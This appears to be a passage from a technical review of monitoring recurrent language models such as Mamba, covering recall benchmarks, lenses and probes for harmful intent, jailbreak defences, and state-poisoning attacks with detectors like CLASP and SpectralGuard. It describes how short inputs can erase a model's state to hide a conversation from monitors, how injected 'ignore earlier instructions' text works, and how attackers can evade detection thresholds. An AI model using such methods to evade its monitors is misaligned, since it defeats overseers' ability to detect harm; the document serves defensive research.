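A needle test hides a fact in a long text and asks for it at the end. If there is one needle in irrelevant filler, the model only has to keep what stands out. A multi-key test adds similar facts as decoys. The usual phone-book test is even harder for a recurrent model because every entry looks alike and the question comes last, so the model must retain the whole list. RULER combines eight needle tests with five tasks that require following chains of variables, finding frequent words or answering questions about documents.

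*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon et al., 2024) compares three models of about eight billion parameters, all trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. One is a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers. The table gives the models' accuracy on prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

| RULER test | Mamba-2 | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle, first version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
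| Needle among decoys, first version | 40% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| Needle among decoys, third version | 5.5% | 58% | 96% |
| Several needles to recall | 49% | 95% | 98% |
| Average of all 13 tests | 52% | 78% | 82% |

A perfect single-needle score is little evidence that a model has retained the rest of a prompt. On the phone-book test, Mamba-2 became unreliable beyond about 1,000 tokens, while the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 and the hybrid was perfect up to 5,500.

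Newer recurrent designs do somewhat better but have the same weakness. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models on six retrieval tasks with real text of about 2,000 tokens. Mamba-2 averaged 26.8%, the better version of its successor Mamba-3 28.9%, and the paper's own recurrent model 31.3%. A transformer scored 34.4% and the best hybrid 37.5%. The comparison favours the hybrids, because their attention covered the last 2,000 tokens, which was nearly all of the input. On RULER prompts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the new recurrent model averaged 72.8% with a single needle but 11.4% with decoys.

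Hybrids still score well on much longer prompts. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) tested a model that combines full attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size state. The model scored 99.4% on a RULER test with several questions and 128,000 tokens of text, compared with 95.6% for a model with full attention throughout.

### Why a failed retrieval doesn't rule out a probe

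A model can fail to retrieve a fact that its memory contains. Transformers show this most clearly because their full cache has an entry for every token. In Waleffe and colleagues' experiments, a transformer extended to 32,000 tokens scored 0.35% on RULER's variable-tracking test. It tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt instead of answering the question. Li and colleagues' transformer averaged 6.0 on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while Mamba-2 averaged 12.5. The transformer probably scored lower because many of the documents were longer than the texts it was trained on. In both cases, a monitor could still have found the information the model failed to retrieve in the cache.

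Recurrent models also retain facts that they can't state correctly. In Waleffe and colleagues' phone-book test, Mamba models that gave a wrong number often still had several correct digits in the right places, which the researchers call "fuzzy memory". A monitor might be able to use such fragments, for example to decide which of ten known phone numbers was in the prompt.

Yarden and colleagues trained probes that recovered less information from the state when the model performed worse. But the probes were linear and covered one synthetic task, so a stronger probe might have recovered more. Poor recall by the model is a warning that a probe may also fail, and the warning is more serious if several kinds of probe do fail.

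Successful recall is easier to interpret. If the model reliably answers a question that it can answer only by remembering a detail from the prompt, its state must contain that detail. An operator could use this by copying the state, adding a question such as "Which company did the user name?" and running the model from the copy to get an answer. This monitor would have the same weaknesses in recall as the model, and an attack that makes the model misbehave might also distort the monitor's answers.

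### Names, quantities and exact wording

If a long prompt asks for help with a fraudulent payment, an investigator will want the company, the sum and the account number. Mamba's state preserved these kinds of detail worst in the auto-encoder study. At the 1.4-billion-parameter model's omission rate for numbers, and assuming independent losses, five number tokens would all survive only 28% of the time. This estimate is generous, because the omission rate comes from passages of only 256 tokens, and the study counts a token as retained if it appears anywhere in the reconstruction, even if the decoder has attached the sum to the wrong company.

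A fluent decoder may also fill a gap with a plausible but false detail. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which 42 became 57. On news text, the wrong numbers from the 1.4-billion-parameter model were off by an average of about twice the original value. A few large errors can dominate such an average, but it suggests an investigator couldn't rely on even a number's order of magnitude.

Exact wording can matter as much as numbers. A few words much earlier in the text may determine whether a passage is a threat or a quotation of one. If the state loses those words, a decoder may fill in whichever version is more common. Unusual wording is probably more likely to be lost, since hard-to-predict text lost more tokens. An attacker who writes in code or odd spellings might therefore leave less recoverable text in the state, although researchers have not tested this on attacks. The gap between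 the two dialects also means that a monitor that relied on reconstruction would work less well for some groups of users than for others.

An operator who knows in advance which details matter could ask the model to remember them at the start of the prompt. Waleffe and colleagues found that Mamba models recalled more of a phone book when the name to look up came before the list, though accuracy still fell before the list reached 4,096 tokens. Saving copies of the state as the model reads the prompt would also help with details that it stores and later loses, including any that an attacker erases. Neither measure is reliable for a detail whose importance becomes clear only later, because the gates may not have written it strongly enough to recover. The operator would have to check the transcript for names, sums and quotations, and the state would be more useful for questions about the prompt's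 general subject or intent.

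## Reading concepts and harmful intent in a recurrent model

A recurrent state may still hold a prompt's subject or intent after it has lost the names, sums and exact wording. The closest evidence comes from two papers from September 2026. Wang and Reid searched the state for concepts that a model infers while reading, and Bosco and Srinivasan, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained probes for harmful intent on a recurrent chat model.

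### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced for transformers. The lens translates a vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. A researcher builds one for each layer as follows:

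1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the layer's residual stream vector at each token.
2. Calculate how a small change in each number of that vector would change the final layer's vectors, at the same token and at all later ones.
3. Average the results over many tokens and prompts.

If $r_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $z_u$ is the final layer's vector at token $u$, the average is

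$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial r_{\ell,t}} \sum_{u \ge t} z_u\right].$$

$J_\ell$ is a table of derivatives, or Jacobian. To read a new vector, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were in the final layer's format. The Jacobian lens corrects for the average effect of the later layers on the vector. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid calculated the exact derivatives at 200 places in ordinary text and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 near the end. The lens is therefore a rough translation in the early layers, where the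 right translation depends heavily on context.

### Applying the lens to a recurrent state

The state lens uses derivatives with respect to the recurrent state instead of the residual stream. A change in the state affects the layer's output at the current token, and it also carries over into the next state. If $G_t$ is the total effect on the final layer and $R_t$ is the part that passes through the current output, then

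$$G_t = R_t + G_{t+1} A_{t+1},$$

where $A_{t+1}$ holds the decay factors. Averaging $G_t$ gives the lens. Content that will soon fade gets little weight, because each further step multiplies its effect by another decay factor.

The lens for each Mamba-2 layer has about 1.7 billion entries, because it maps the layer's whole state to a final-layer vector. The lens isn't trained on labels, so it doesn't have the overfitting risk of a large probe.

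Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens. They left out the first 16 tokens and the last one, so the lenses reflect effects on text at most 110 tokens ahead. It is unknown whether they would work on a state built up over tens of thousands of tokens.

### What the lens finds in Mamba-2

Each test prompt requires a concept that it doesn't state. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", the model may represent Seattle as an intermediate step before reaching Canada. Wang and Reid looked for the unstated concept at every layer and recorded its best rank. The score is 1 if that rank is first, about 0.5 if it is tenth, and 0 if the concept never reaches the top hundred.

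| Task | Mamba-2 residual stream | Mamba-2 state | Both combined | State, scrambled | Pythia residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasoning steps ("multihop") | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.470 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.324 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
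| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Spelling errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.377 |

The state gave better readings than the residual stream on all six tasks, and combining the two helped further on five. In the scrambled control, the researchers shuffled the state's numbers before applying the lens. This control scored low, so the lens wasn't just producing likely words, except perhaps in poetry, where the real state did only slightly better than the scrambled one.

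These readings come from the state just after it took in the current token, so they may partly reflect that token rather than what the state already held. On the spelling task, the correction enters the state with the current token. Wang and Reid also read the state one step earlier and got broadly the same results on every task except spelling.

The scores also don't measure false alarms. The researchers knew which concept to look for and could pick the best of 63 layers. Anyone building a monitor to search for "explosives" would need to know how often the word ranks highly at some layer when the prompt is unrelated to explosives.

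### Concepts that stay readable as the text goes on

In the Space Needle example, Seattle appeared in both lenses when Mamba-2 reached the end of "Needle". It then ranked first in the state lens at layer 28 for every token to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top hundred at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned only at the end. A monitor that checked the residual stream during that phrase would have missed Seattle, even though it was still readable in the state.

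Wang and Reid also give a counterexample. Asked about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, Mamba-2 correctly answered 5, for May. "May" appeared in the residual stream late in the prompt but never in the state lens's top hundred. The model may have worked out the month only when it needed it. Both examples are hand-picked, so they show that each pattern occurs but not how often.

In a more systematic test with lists, the models read 80 names of countries, people and cities. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the names read so far appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the count averaged 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 2.1 for Pythia.

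The Pythia figure comes from its residual stream at the current comma, and the researchers did not read its attention cache, so the comparison does not show that the recurrent models remember more. Pythia scores higher in a fairer comparison between residual streams, where the published ranges imply about 0.8 names for Mamba-1 and 0.5 for Mamba-2. The Mamba lenses also had 63 layers in which to find a name, while Pythia's had 31. The number of layers greatly affects the count, since Mamba-1's was only 0.3 when the researchers read a small subset of its layers.

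The count is a poor measure of capacity for other reasons too. Mamba-1's state is an eighth the size of Mamba-2's but yielded slightly more names. A different analysis of the same readings found nearly 19 names in each model. A lens that simply predicted more cities during a list of cities would also sometimes name one the model had already read. Counting equally common names that were not on the list would show how many of the hits were due to chance.

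### Whether the model uses what the lens reads

Wang and Reid edited the state to see whether the lens's directions affect behaviour. They prompted Mamba-2 to name a member of a category, such as a country, and pushed its state from the direction for its own answer towards the direction for another. The new answer entered the model's five most likely next tokens in 258 of 335 trials. Random pushes of the same size never had this effect, so the directions can influence the model's output.

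Reasoning was much harder to redirect. If a question about language depends on Brazil and the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico, the model should answer "Spanish". Editing Mamba-2's state produced the required answer in 2 of 90 trials, compared with 1 without the edit. Editing the state of Mamba-3, a newer model in the family, produced it in 16 of 90. In another test, the researchers removed up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct.

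So the lens can read concepts that the model may not rely on, at least in the form the lens finds them. If it doesn't, an attacker might be able to hide them from a monitor without weakening the attack.

The lens also reads only single tokens. It might find "poison" in the state, but the word could come from either a murder mystery or a request for help with a murder. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a probe for intent.

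### Probes for harmful intent in Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan mainly studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a purely recurrent chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained linear probes on several quantities that its layers compute for each token, averaged over the prompt. To stop the probes from relying on style, they built harmful and harmless test prompts from the same sentence templates and matched them for length.

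| What the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the text alone | 0.54 |
| Coefficients for reading from the state ($C_t$) | 0.78 |
| Coefficients for writing to the state ($B_t$) | 0.79 |
| Selection gate ($\Delta_t$) | 0.95 |
| The layer's output | 0.99 |

A probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in a model without attention, even when their form is the same. The result also holds for Codestral Mamba, a Mamba-2 model, where a probe on the layer's output reached 1.00. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* reports a preliminary finding that layers in Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-J respond differently to jailbreaks than to benign prompts.

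If harmful requests open the selection gate wider, the state should preserve them better than ordinary text, as it did the marked phone-book entries. But the AUROC shows only that the gate values differ, and the difference could instead make the state keep less. The model doesn't appear to need this difference to refuse. When the researchers fixed the gate at a constant, the model refused 95.8% of harmful requests in a small test, compared with 91.7% before, and the probe on the layer's output worked as well as before.

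None of these probes reads the recurrent state itself. Bosco and Srinivasan write of decoding harm from the "selective-scan state", but their measurements cover the gate, the coefficients and the output. The output at each token is

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $D x_t$ is a shortcut that passes the layer's current input straight through. A high score for $y_t$ could come from either term. The shortcut clearly matters for refusals, since adding a refusal signal to that term alone reduced the success of a jailbreak from 100% to 17.5%, although the model also refused many more innocent requests.

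### Borrowing a probe from a transformer

Harmful intent seems to take a similar form in very different models. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba, collected the vectors in two matrices, $X_L$ and $X_F$, and looked for the rotation that best aligns them:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_L - X_F \rVert.$$

They then rotated a harm probe trained on Llama and applied it to Falcon-Mamba. The rotated probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the matched prompts, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. When they held out each category of harm in turn from all fitting, both probes averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated probe scored 0.75.

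The paper's conclusion that the models share one representation of refusal is too strong. It rests on the claim that a rotation cannot create a direction that wasn't there, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can send any one direction to any other, and fitting it on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts encourages it to line up the two models' harm directions. Both probes perform poorly on the same category, but this isn't decisive either, because a rotation that turned the Llama probe into a copy of Falcon-Mamba's own would have the same result.

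The direction still affects behaviour after the transfer. Removing the rotated Llama direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as removing its own direction did (41.5%). Removing a random direction had no such effect (9.0%). In RWKV-6, a recurrent model of a different design, the difference between removing the transferred direction and removing a random one was smaller (54.7% versus 32.3%).

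Borrowing a direction from another model can reduce the number of labels a monitor needs. Suppose an operator has many labelled prompts for a transformer but only 64 for a new recurrent model. On a category of harm absent from those 64, a direction borrowed from the transformer, using a map that can stretch vectors as well as rotate them, caught 74.2% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A direction fitted on the 64 labels alone caught 62.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the figures were 65.7% and 57.9%, so the borrowed direction still missed about a third of the harmful prompts despite an AUROC of 0.92. When the test prompts resembled the labelled ones, borrowing had no advantage.

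### Fresh output and accumulated sum

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried to make the model refuse by adding a direction to its vectors. Like AnchorKV's harm direction, it was the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. They estimated the direction both from a layer's output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream, and from the residual stream itself.

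The residual stream accumulates over *layers* at a single token, whereas the recurrent state accumulates over *tokens* within a single layer. An experiment in which a fresh output works better than the residual stream therefore doesn't directly show whether a monitor can read an old token from the state.

The researchers kept the size of the push constant to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of where they added it. The table gives the success rate of prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the answer should begin. Without a defence, the jailbreak worked 98% of the time on both models.

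| Direction estimated from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The result depended heavily on where the researchers estimated the direction and only slightly on where they added it. Adding the direction mostly reduced Falcon-Mamba's text to repetitive nonsense, which the judge model counted as compliance, so the 100% compliance rate does not show that it gave many harmful answers.

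The paper's rule that the direction "must be read" at the fresh output holds at the push strengths it uses, but a direction read from the residual stream can also work if the push is gentle enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, one such push cut the attack's success rate from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent. Doubling its strength raised the rate to 100% as the text began to break down.

A monitor only has to detect harm, and the residual stream may be adequate for that. A probe on Llama's residual stream separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. An operator who only wants to detect harm should test both the residual stream and the fresh output, though anyone who also wants to steer the model has a good reason to use the fresh output.

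### What the detector adds in practice

The full defence uses a probe to score the prompt once. If the score is high enough, the defence adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. On Falcon-Mamba, with answers of 64 tokens, this reduced the success rate of prefix injection from 98% to 5%, and of role-play jailbreaks from 81.5% to 30%. At 256 tokens, the rates rose to 17.5% and 55%, and most of the answers were incoherent.

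Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that the steering adds no protection of its own. When they replaced it with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector, attacks succeeded just as rarely. On a set of innocent requests that sound especially harmful, the steered model refused 46.3%, the model with the fixed message refused 47.5%, and the undefended model refused 32.5%. The detector is therefore the useful part for an operator, and the fixed message is at least as good a response as steering.

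The detector is less reliable than its AUROC of 0.99 suggests. It wrongly flagged 21% of those difficult innocent requests. An early version also flagged 78% of harmless prompts when the researchers wrapped them in the text of a known jailbreak, because it had learned to recognise the wrapper. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data reduced that rate to zero.

That remedy failed only on the output of the Mamba layers in the hybrid model Zamba2, where a retrained probe still flagged every wrapped harmless prompt. The same training fixed the probe on the attention layers' output. In RWKV-6, the detector instead missed harmful prompts. A well-known role-play wrapper called "Do Anything Now" reduced its hit rate from 100% to zero, and a probe taken from Llama missed the wrapped prompts too. A monitor for a new recurrent model would need its own tests with disguised requests, both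 harmful and harmless.

### Reading each token as the model processes it

The harm probes score a vector available at each token as the model reads, and the monitor combines the scores. It can keep the score for an early request even if the recurrent state later loses all information about that request. At two bytes per score, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would need 200 kilobytes. The fixed size of the state therefore limits this kind of monitor much less than one that waits until the end of the prompt.

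However, the operator has to choose the probe in advance. Applying a new probe later would require either saving the vectors or running the model on the transcript again. In Falcon-Mamba, each layer's output has 4,096 numbers per token, so saving one layer's output for the same prompt would take about 800 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

A probe that reads a layer's output as the model processes a prompt still relies on the model's memory when harm depends on distant parts of the prompt. If a user defines "the cake" as a bomb and asks 20,000 tokens later how to bake it, the layer's output will show that the request is harmful only if the state still carries the definition. If the state has lost the definition, the probe will probably miss the request, but the model won't connect the request to a bomb either. The risk is that the state retains enough for the model to give dangerous help but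 too little for the probe to detect the request.

Many-shot jailbreaking could cause a different failure. In the transformer that Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied, accumulated examples made a harmful question look less harmful. If the same happens in Falcon-Mamba, a probe should still catch the first few questions, but it may miss the last one, which is the one the attacker wants answered.

The experiments so far don't establish how well these methods work on long prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's probes average over at most 128 tokens of the prompt. In their longest test, which added harmless sentences after a harmful request, the original detector fired on 81% of prompts with four added sentences but only 6% with eight. With a threshold recalibrated on harmless prompts, or with more weight on the most suspicious tokens, it fired on every prompt, even with 256 added sentences. But if the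 128-token limit applied here too, the detector never received most of those sentences, and the limit alone would have made its scores level off.

Even without that doubt, the test would not measure memory, because the harmful request came first and the added sentences could not change its vectors. To find out what the state keeps, researchers could place a harmful request at the start, follow it with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of harmless text, and train a probe on the final state at each length. Matched prompts with a harmless request at the start would show whether the probe detects harm or just the presence of a request. Researchers could also train a probe on the layer's output at the time of the request and compare the two probes' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, to measure how much accuracy a monitor loses by waiting.

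## Short inputs that erase a recurrent state, and how they are detected

A probe can find an early request in the final state only if nothing later in the prompt has erased it. Ordinary text erases a recurrent model's state gradually, but in state poisoning an attacker inserts a short input that erases most of it within a few tokens. The attacker may want the model to lose the developer's instructions. A user who has already obtained a harmful answer could also add such an input to hide the exchange, since a monitor that reads the state at the end of the conversation might find little trace of it.

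### How a few tokens can empty a state

The attack exploits the decay factor in Mamba's update rule. After $L$ tokens with the same factor $a$, a share $a^L$ of the old content is left. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, reports an average decay factor of 0.98 for ordinary prompts and 0.32 for prompts optimised to make a small Mamba model forget. Over six tokens, that gives

$$0.98^6 \approx 0.89, \qquad 0.32^6 \approx 0.001.$$

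The attack leaves 0.1% of the recurrent state's old content, compared with 89% for ordinary text. Ordinary text would take about 340 tokens to erase as much.

These factors describe the part of the state that fades most slowly. With $A = -1$, a factor of 0.98 corresponds to a selection gate of about 0.02, and a factor of 0.32 to a gate of about 1.1. Other parts of the state fade faster, so the attack has less to erase there. In the part of an untrained Mamba channel that fades sixteen times as fast, a gate of 0.02 already leaves only about 14% of the original content after six tokens.

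*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, a January 2026 study from Ghent University, derives how long a poisoning input has to be. Suppose that each of its tokens shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, and that the last token writes new content of size $m$. The new content outweighs the old once

$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h \rVert / m)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

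If the old state is 100 times as large as the new content, five tokens are enough at $\rho = 0.32$, while 228 are needed at $\rho = 0.98$. The derivation doesn't show that a trained model has tokens with such large gates. The formula also covers ordinary fading, since almost any text shrinks a Mamba state a little. Only experiments can show how short an effective input can be.

Six tokens can be enough to nearly erase the state of the first layer of Mamba-2.8B. The Ghent researchers found inputs of this length that left the layer's state almost the same whether or not a document had come before them (the cosine similarity reached 0.997). But most of the inputs they optimised for this effect did less damage to the model's answers than plain English sentences did. Erasing the first layer's state is therefore not enough to remove the document's information from the whole model.

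A precise enough reader could in principle amplify a remnant of 0.1%, but whether the remnant survives depends largely on rounding. Neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a remnant that small mostly vanishes when the layer adds full-sized new content to the same number. In a 32-bit format, much of it would survive.

### What the poisoning benchmark found

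The Ghent benchmark tests whether a model can still answer questions about a text after reading a poisoning phrase. It uses 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers from late 2025, which are too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. For each abstract, the model must judge one true and one false statement. GPT-5 wrote these questions, and a person and a second AI model checked them. Each prompt contains one abstract, the phrase, up to six unrelated abstracts, and the questions, in that order. The researchers wrote seven phrases in ordinary language, without access to any model's weights.

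They report a skill score, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

$$\text{skill} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right).$$

The seven phrases reduced Mamba-2.8B's skill score by 62% on average, while the matched transformer, Pythia-2.8B, lost nothing. However, Mamba's score was only 0.242 to begin with, which corresponds to 149 correct answers out of 240. A fall of 62% brings that down to about 131. If answers varied like independent coin tosses, a difference of 18 would be a little over two standard errors, so the average loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. The strongest phrase cost 27 answers and the mildest only five. (Both conditions used the same questions, so a paired test could be more sensitive than this estimate.)

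Pythia is a poor control because its clean score was only 0.033, or four correct answers more than guessing would give, so it had little room to fall. SmolLM3, a transformer with three billion parameters, and two larger Llama models are better controls, and the phrases didn't harm them either. But these three models are instruction-tuned and Mamba-2.8B is not, so the difference could come from the training rather than the type of memory. An instruction-tuned recurrent model, such as Falcon-Mamba, would make a fairer comparison.

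A scoring error made one phrase appear to reduce Mamba's accuracy to zero. The scoring program cut the first letter off every answer that followed the phrase, so it marked them all wrong. With correct parsing, Mamba's accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 61.5% without a phrase. When the researchers used another AI model to search for more damaging phrases, the same error caused the low scores for 38 of the 146 phrases it tried on Mamba.

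Of the remaining phrases, the most harmful lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A control phrase with the same format but the opposite meaning still lowered it by 5.4 points, while an unrelated sentence about a lighthouse reduced it by about one point. Both damaging phrases imitated an answer the model had already given. The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from this format rather than from any instruction to forget.

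An imitation answer could make the model lose the abstract or behave as if the task were finished, and accuracy alone can't show which happened. Researchers could train a probe to recover facts about the abstract from the state, then compare its success after a poisoning phrase with its success after a neutral sentence of the same length. If the probe did equally well, the abstract would still be in the state and the model would have stopped using it. The benchmark tests recall of research abstracts, so it doesn't show whether a poisoned model would forget a developer's safety instructions.

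### Results for Mamba-2 and hybrid models

The table compares five models when the prompt included a reminder, just before the questions, to remember the abstract. It leaves out the phrase that caused the scoring error.

| Model | Design | Skill without a phrase | Average with six phrases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 0.275 | 0.147 | 0.083–0.217 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.058–0.192 |
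| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0–0.217 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.967 | 0.900–1.000 |

The phrases had no consistent effect on Mamba-2. In theory, its shared decay factors could help an attacker, because a single small factor wipes a whole head, or hinder one, because the attacker has to produce small factors in many heads at once. A search for phrases aimed specifically at Mamba-2 was more successful, and 37 of the 95 it tried brought the skill score to zero. However, Mamba-2 had answered only 56% of questions correctly before the attack, and its lowest accuracy afterwards was about 46%. These phrases, too, imitated a completed answer.

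Both hybrids resisted the plain phrases, as one would expect if their attention layers can still look up the abstract. However, Nemotron's score dropped to 0.683 with the phrase that was omitted from the table. This result needs rechecking because that phrase led to misread answers in several other models.

Jamba did worse in a test of prompt injection, in which text inside a document gives the model an instruction that competes with the user's. The researchers scored how successfully the model carried out the injected task, from 0 to 1, across three kinds of task. They placed the instruction in the document either alone or after other text meant to distract the model. One version of the distracting text imitated a completed answer, and another also included formatting characters and an order to ignore earlier instructions.

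| Model | Instruction alone | After an imitation answer | After the combined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks* attributes the rise in attack success against Jamba, from 0.490 to 0.743, to the corruption of its recurrent state. Results from the Llama models give this some support, because the combined text helped the attack less in the smaller model and hindered it in the larger one. But the imitation answer alone raised success by 46% in both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no recurrent state. Similar phrases had also left Jamba's recall almost perfect. Jamba may instead have had less training to resist injected instructions. Developers of hybrid models have good reason to test for this weakness, whatever its cause.

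### A possible trace inside the model

The Ghent researchers also looked for signs of poisoning inside Mamba-2.8B. At the token just after each phrase, they measured the norm, or length, of the vector that each of the model's 64 blocks passes on. In blocks 28 to 37, larger norms went with lower skill scores. The relation was strongest at block 29, with a correlation of −0.97. The norm there was 9.49 without a phrase and between 9.80 and 12.06 with one. The researchers suggested that a monitor could check these norms for signs of an attack.

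That correlation falls to about −0.10 once the scoring error is corrected. It rests on eight points, one for the clean prompt and one for each phrase, and the phrase with the largest norm is the one wrongly scored as zero. Without that phrase the correlation is about −0.94, so the other seven points still fit the pattern, but a monitor based on the norm would have given its strongest alert for a phrase that did almost no harm. The ten blocks are also the best of 64, which makes a strong correlation among so few points less surprising.

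### CLASP: screening text before the model reads it

The same research group then built a detector from these internal signals. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) runs each document through a separate copy of Mamba-2.8B before the main model reads it. The main model can have any design because CLASP does not use its internal signals.

For each token, CLASP calculates 409 features from the vectors that the Mamba blocks pass on:

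- **Selected coordinates.** Thirteen coordinates of these vectors were unusually active during poisoning phrases. Taking each one at the blocks where this happened gives 45 features.
- **Summary statistics.** Fourteen figures, including the mean, the norm and several percentiles, describe the whole vector at each of 26 blocks, which gives another 364.

XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, then gives each token a probability of belonging to an attack. The main results use the 200 most informative features. CLASP flags a document if any token scores above the threshold. It judges each token from that token's features alone, so that it can't memorise the phrases as sequences. This also means it can't tell whether a word like "System" opens an attack or an ordinary line about computer skills.

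The researchers used 2,483 résumés, averaging 1,268 tokens. They made three versions of each: the original, a copy with one or two of 15 poisoning phrases at random places, and a copy with matched harmless phrases at the same places. On résumés that CLASP hadn't seen, but with phrases that it had, its document-level F1 was 99.3%. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall, the share of attacks caught, and is high only when both are.)

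To simulate new attacks, the researchers sorted the phrases into three groups by strategy and trained CLASP with one group left out each time. The F1 scores were 94.3%, 98.3% and 82.2%, an average of 91.6%. CLASP did worst on the most varied group, which mixed special control tokens with messages about safety or deleted memory. The researchers chose the alarm threshold for each experiment using the same documents on which they scored CLASP, which inflates the results. An operator facing a new attack would have to set the threshold without having seen that attack.

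A third of the test documents contained an attack, a far higher share than any employer is likely to receive. The published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% with familiar phrases and 9% with the hardest new group. If ten résumés in 10,000 contained an attack, CLASP would catch about ten and wrongly flag 40 with familiar phrases. With the hardest new group, it would catch eight and wrongly flag about 920. Semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I" often caused errors, so false alarms could be more common in some writing styles than in others. Le Mercier and colleagues advise operators to have a person review the flagged documents.

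The researchers argue that CLASP detects a signature of state corruption and should therefore work on other kinds of document without retraining. The corrected benchmark makes this doubtful. The phrase that hardly lowered Mamba's accuracy is one that CLASP learned to treat as an attack, and the phrase that lowered it by 5.4 points is one of CLASP's harmless controls. CLASP may have learned to recognise the meaning or wording of these phrases, which is useful for filtering known attacks but isn't the same as detecting that a model's state has lost information. The researchers didn't test CLASP on other kinds of document or against an attacker who knew about it.

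### SpectralGuard: watching the decay factors

At every token, SpectralGuard calculates the "spectral radius" of each layer's update, which in Mamba is the layer's largest decay factor. If even the largest factor is small, all of that layer's old content is shrinking fast. The simple version raises an alarm when the spectral radius in one layer falls below a threshold, while the full version combines statistics from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M in a linear classifier.

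| Version | Attacker | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the monitor | 0.619 | 67% |
| One layer | Avoids the threshold | 0.370 | 32% |
| All layers | Unaware of the monitor | 0.961 | 6% |
| All layers | Avoids the threshold | 0.950 | 6% |
| All layers | Imitates normal statistics across layers | 0.842 | 10% |

Half of the prompts in the main test were attacks, so a detector that always raised the alarm would score 0.667, which is higher than the one-layer version's score. The full version does much better, but its 6% false-alarm rate is still high for a service where attacks are rare.

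It is also unclear what the full version detects. Bonetto describes the harmless prompts as Wikipedia text and the attacks as text with the words shuffled. In the one-layer results for the same model, the average decay factor was almost the same for the attacks (0.9090) and the harmless prompts (0.9086). The fall from 0.98 to 0.32 comes from a different experiment with optimised prompts, in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. The F1 of 0.961 may therefore reflect an unusual pattern that shuffled words leave across the layers, so it is weak evidence that SpectralGuard can detect the erasure of a state.

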